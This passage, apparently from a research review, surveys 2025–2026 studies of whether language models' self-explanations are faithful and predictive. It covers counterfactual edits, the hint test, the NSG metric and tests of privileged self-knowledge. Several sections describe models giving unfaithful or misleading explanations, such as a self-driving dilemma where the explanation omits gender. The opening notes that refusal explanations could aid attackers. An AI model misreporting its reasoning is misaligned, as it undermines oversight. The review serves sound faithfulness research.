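There is another risk, which his reply doesn't cover. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* that a report that helps an auditor understand why a model refused a harmful request could also help an attacker write a harmful request that the model accepts.

### Tables and ordinary text

Mayne told the Oxford Internet Institute that the findings raise "serious concerns" about using models in settings such as healthcare and finance. The tables had at most four features, and no doctors or lenders took part, so the study can't show how often a bad counterfactual would lead to a bad decision. Mayne and colleagues argue that models which fail on such simple inputs will probably struggle more on realistic ones. This is persuasive for finding the smallest change that flips an answer, since more features mean more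 possible changes to search, but less so for finding any change that flips it, because ordinary text often contains words that clearly determine the answer.

Other researchers' results on text vary a lot with the task. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models on six datasets. When asked directly for a counterfactual to a short film review, six of the seven produced a valid one at least 84% of the time. On school maths problems, where the model had to rewrite the question so that its answer became a particular new number, no model exceeded 13% with a direct request. The researchers also asked the models to first pick out the parts of the problem behind their answer and then change only those. One Mistral model then reached 74%, but the other six stayed at 10% or below. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B had to make the answer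 25, but it wrote a problem whose correct answer was 22 and then answered 26. Failures like this are partly failures of arithmetic, so they are weaker evidence about self-knowledge than the table results.

The same study shows why the check needs a fresh conversation. With the plain request, the same Mistral model's validity on the maths problems was 0% when it was given only the rewritten problem, and 86% when it was also given the earlier exchange, which included the target number. With the two-step request, including the earlier exchange cut validity from 74% to 1%.

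In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report results that seem at first to contradict Mayne's. They asked ten Llama and Qwen models for minimal edits that would change the models' own predictions on film reviews and on short texts in a logical-inference task. The largest models' edits succeeded more than 80% of the time, and the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

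Part of the difference comes from the range of models tested. Kalyvas and colleagues started at 1 billion parameters, and most of the improvement they found came below 27 billion, the size of the smallest model in Mayne's study. They also measured how much of the original text survived, not how far the edit went beyond the smallest change that would flip the prediction. In an example from their prompts, "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". This edit flips the prediction, but a much smaller one might have done so too. Large models may be good at finding the words that matter and still fail to identify the smallest change needed.

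Users who can rerun the model have a simple way to screen out invalid counterfactuals. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) had models generate many candidates and kept those that passed a check. This produces valid explanations, but it relies on the check rather than on the model's self-knowledge.

### Newer models

Zeng and colleagues came closest to repeating the test on newer models. Their benchmark of nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour includes a version of Mayne's task, in which the model writes a small edit that should change its answer. They scored only whether the answer changed, not how small the edit was, so the finding about minimality is still based on the models of early 2025.

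The researchers' other questions showed that models still struggled to predict what would change their answers. In one example, they added a false note about a person's weight to a simple sum. GPT-5.5 then changed its answer in 9 of 10 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, though both had predicted that the note would make no difference. The best overall score among 18 models was 0.147, where 1 is perfect and 0 is roughly what a fixed guess would score.

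Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, how often they would do things such as give in to a user who wrongly disagreed. The models' answers barely correlated with what they did (0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. The frontier models predicted their own behavior no more accurately than the smaller ones, which counts against Mayne's suggestion that self-knowledge might be a by-product of more reinforcement learning.

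Training aimed directly at the problem has worked better, as Mayne and colleagues expected. Zeng and colleagues rewarded three open models for correct predictions about themselves. The overall scores of all three rose, and some of the improvement carried over to kinds of question they had not trained on. The researchers found no consistent sign that the models used privileged self-knowledge, which an outside observer could not obtain. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that training models to predict the effects of edits to their prompts also helped on a separate test using planted hints. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes an objective very close to what Mayne had in mind, rewarding a model when its description of its behaviour in one conversation matches what it does in another.

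One difficulty is that training a model to describe itself can also change how it behaves. Blandfort and Pawar found that their fine-tuned models partly described their behaviour from before fine-tuning, and that the gains did not extend far beyond the behaviour used in training. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. A trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than they matched the behaviour of the earlier model that supplied its training examples.

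## Whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour, 2026

In Mayne's 2025 study, models mostly failed to give the smallest change that would flip an answer. His next study was closer to ordinary use and tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict what it will decide in a similar case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations improved these predictions for all 18 models tested. Mayne and Justin Singh Kang of the University of California, Berkeley, contributed equally to the paper, which came out in February 2026 and later appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

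The study is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what determined the model's answer. An explanation can be faithful without having caused the answer, just as a driver who has stopped can accurately explain why they braked. In a post about the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues accepted earlier evidence that explanations are more faithful when the model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer. But they expect more capable models to do more of their reasoning internally, so the text will less often cause the answer. They therefore think researchers should care about faithfulness "regardless of causality".

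### Why the hint test stopped working

Nobody can observe a model's true reasons directly, so researchers test the faithfulness of its explanations indirectly. In the best-known method, from Turpin and colleagues in 2023, researchers add a misleading hint to a question, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B and its explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation is unfaithful.

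This test exposed many unfaithful explanations in older models, but newer ones tend to ignore the hints. If a hint doesn't affect a model's answer, a faithful explanation needn't mention it, so the test can't show whether the model's explanations are faithful. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. They report that Claude Opus 4 was the first Anthropic model to show signs of reliably ignoring the hints, and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

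Hints still change the answers of some recent models. In August 2026 *Would this change your answer?* reported two hint tests on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, each with 150 cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. The researchers had switched off the model's extended reasoning, which may have made it easier to sway.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

Mayne and colleagues started from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. If a model's explanation for a heart disease diagnosis is the patient's age, an observer might expect a different answer for a younger but otherwise identical patient.

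In their test the observer is another language model, called the predictor. It sees the original question, the first model's answer and a counterfactual version of the question, and predicts how the first model will answer that version. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is the share of the predictor's errors that disappears once it reads the explanations:

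$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%. An NSG of 100% means perfect prediction, 0% means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

The score depends heavily on which counterfactuals the researchers choose. Some earlier methods changed one feature at a time, which can produce impossible cases. One such method turned a breast cancer patient in her sixties into a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. Mayne and colleagues avoided this by pairing existing records from public datasets, choosing records that differed in at most two features. Six datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income,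 staff turnover and bank marketing. A seventh contained generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers took 1,000 pairs from each dataset and averaged the results over five predictors.

### How much the explanations helped

The explanations raised predictor accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, which gives NSGs of 11% to 37%. The smallest models did worst, with Qwen 3 0.6B scoring 11% and Gemma 3 1B scoring 18%. Among the larger models, size mattered little. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored highest at 37%, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 28%.

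A model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly, however good its explanations are. To measure this effect, Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers from two models. Always predicting Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have given an NSG of 78%, compared with 36% using the model's explanations. For Gemma 3 27B the figures were 91% and 35%, so in both cases randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

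The gains varied much more by subject than by model. The average NSG was 43% on the diabetes questions but 6% on the self-driving dilemmas, where all four Gemma models had negative scores. Two models scored only 9% and 3% on a separate set of written questions about social stereotypes. Explanations seem much less useful when ethics or social bias is involved, though these datasets also differ in other ways.

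The explanations raised the accuracy of the three weaker predictors by 11 to 12 percentage points, but raised that of the two stronger ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, by only about 5. This is partly because the stronger two had less room to improve. But their accuracy figures also imply a lower NSG, which adjusts for that room, of about 23%, against roughly a third for the weaker three.

Part of the gain came from reducing the weaker predictors' bias towards expecting the first model's answer to change. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 30–39% of the time without the explanation and 15–20% with it. Mayne and colleagues rightly count this in the explanations' favour, but a sensible explanation from any source might have reduced the bias in the same way.

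All five predictors were language models, so the study doesn't show how much people would gain from explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) made a similar comparison with human users as well as model judges. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive, but the comparison covered only one subject area.

A positive NSG also doesn't mean that an explanation is complete. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) tested whether explanations contain enough information to account for a model's output, and found that they generally don't. The two findings are compatible, because a predictor given the explanations still makes two thirds of the errors it made without them.

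### Egregiously misleading explanations

In their post, Mayne and colleagues call an explanation egregiously unfaithful if all five predictors make the wrong prediction after reading it. The published paper uses the milder term "highly misleading". The share of explanations that met this definition ranged from about 6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15% for Qwen 3 0.6B. These figures may overstate the harm, because the definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right before reading the explanation, and some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

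In one of the clearest examples, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can carry on into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women with matching occupations who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, and the explanation never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could explain either reversal, though it is less likely to explain both.

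The wider results don't show a general pattern of models hiding their social biases, although this example might suggest one. On the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the counterfactual changed the person's education or occupation, while changes to race, sex or age made almost no difference to the rate. Mayne and colleagues concluded that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features that matter for the task.

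### Explanations borrowed from other models

An explanation might help because it offers plausible reasons for an answer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. They also excluded predictors from the families involved. The table shows the NSG for the best three models in each family.

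| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently she had joined, and Claude's on her low pay and junior position given her age and degree. In the counterfactual, she had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got each model's new answer right when they read that model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

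Mayne and colleagues inferred that models have privileged self-knowledge, which no outside observer could obtain. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this to hunger: people know they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. A model that reasons before answering might get some of its advantage from rereading that reasoning. But the Gemma 3 models don't reason before answering, and their own explanations still did slightly better. The post suggests that models might be able to examine their own decision process, or that they might have learned facts about themselves during training.

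The inference goes further than the evidence. Explanations borrowed from another model kept 88–95% of the gain, so most of what helped the predictors was not specific to the first model. The other model was explaining its own decision and had no information about how the first model usually behaves.

The remaining advantage could arise without any self-examination. If GPT-5.2 tends to treat new staff as the most likely to leave, that tendency will shape both its explanations and its later predictions. An outsider who had read a few hundred of its answers might have noticed the same tendency. The experiment shows that explanations carry some information specific to the model that wrote them, but it doesn't rule out that an observer could get that information in another way.

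### Giving the outsider the same evidence

In a stricter test, researchers train two models on the same data about one of them, then compare how well each predicts that model. If the model predicts itself better, the reason can't be that it saw more examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models did predict themselves better, but calls the overall evidence mixed.

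In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether and how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without it. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B given the same training. Without training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right 8.9% of the time.

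Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that an advantage like this may depend on similarity between models rather than on a model's access to itself. They trained models to describe what individual features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. On a 100-point scale, Llama scored 76 and Qwen scored 70, but two close relatives of Llama scored 77. Li and colleagues suggest that models explain each other better when their activations are more alike. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that similarity between models also largely explained an apparent advantage in earlier tests of models' judgements about language.

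A single outside model may also be too weak a comparison. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cites the argument that a model with privileged access should outperform any outside method that uses no more computation. In the tasks the paper examined, a simple classifier given only a numerical representation of the input predicted as well as the model did.

*Would this change your answer?* applied the stricter test to much more varied behaviour. Adam Karvonen and three colleagues from Anthropic's fellows programme and staff built CHIVE, an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies to real users. An investigating model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and checks whether the behaviour changes.

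In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. The input names had apparently misled it, because it made the mistake only once in 30 replies after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

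Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of these experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on nearly 24,000 questions about Qwen, and did the same with questions about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. All four trained models came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and only read the conversation.

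The researchers had used the same pair of models as Li and weren't sure why their result differed. One possibility is that privileged access is fragile. Binder and colleagues had found an advantage elsewhere but none on hints. Another possibility is that varied behaviour requires more training data, because both models must first learn how the target generally behaves, and any private information might only become useful after that.

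Li's result shows that one model can learn to predict its own behaviour much better than one other model can, on a task with a single known cause. The CHIVE result shows that this advantage doesn't reliably appear when the causes vary, but it can't rule out self-knowledge that the training failed to draw out. Neither result contradicts Mayne's measurements, which came from models without special training, but both make it harder to attribute the small advantage he found to privileged self-knowledge.

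### Explaining mistakes

Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the main part of Mayne's test, asking whether a model's explanation of its behaviour helped other models predict the effect of an edit. They used five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The ordinary explanations of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B did not help any of them. The researchers then trained both models to write explanations like those from the CHIVE investigations. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

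Karvonen and colleagues, who thanked Mayne for feedback, suggested that their results may differ from his because the tasks were different. This is plausible. When a model classifies a patient by age and blood pressure, its real reasons will often be the obvious medical ones, and another model would probably give similar reasons, which would also explain why borrowed explanations worked so well. But CHIVE selects surprising behaviour, such as Gemma's mistake about the function, where the obvious reasons are less likely to be the real ones.

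Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors access to three tools that read a model's activations, including the sparse autoencoders that Mayne had studied in 2024. On this kind of problem, none of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone. They usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but their output almost never identified the first as the cause of the second.

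### Training models to explain themselves

Mayne and colleagues proposed directly rewarding models for explanations that help others predict the models' behaviour. They had some evidence that ordinary training already makes explanations more useful for this. They examined Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released versions from each stage of training. NSG generally rose during the later stages, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, and reached 34% in the final version of the largest reasoning model. It fell during one stage, which taught some of the models to answer without extended reasoning.

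*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* proposes using existing faithfulness measures as rewards in reinforcement learning. Hase and Potts trained models on a goal closer to the one Mayne and colleagues had in mind, and released their work the same day as the post. According to Karvonen and colleagues, their method gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

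The CHIVE training had a similar weakness. Models learned to answer yes-or-no questions about their behaviour more reliably than they learned to explain it. After training on explanations, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at recognising when a hint had influenced it rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but Qwen3-8B didn't improve.

Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalising departures from the original model's responses. The penalty kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions about itself. *Introspective Coupling* found that a model's explanations kept up with changes in its behaviour during training only if the explanations it was trained on stayed close enough to what it actually did.
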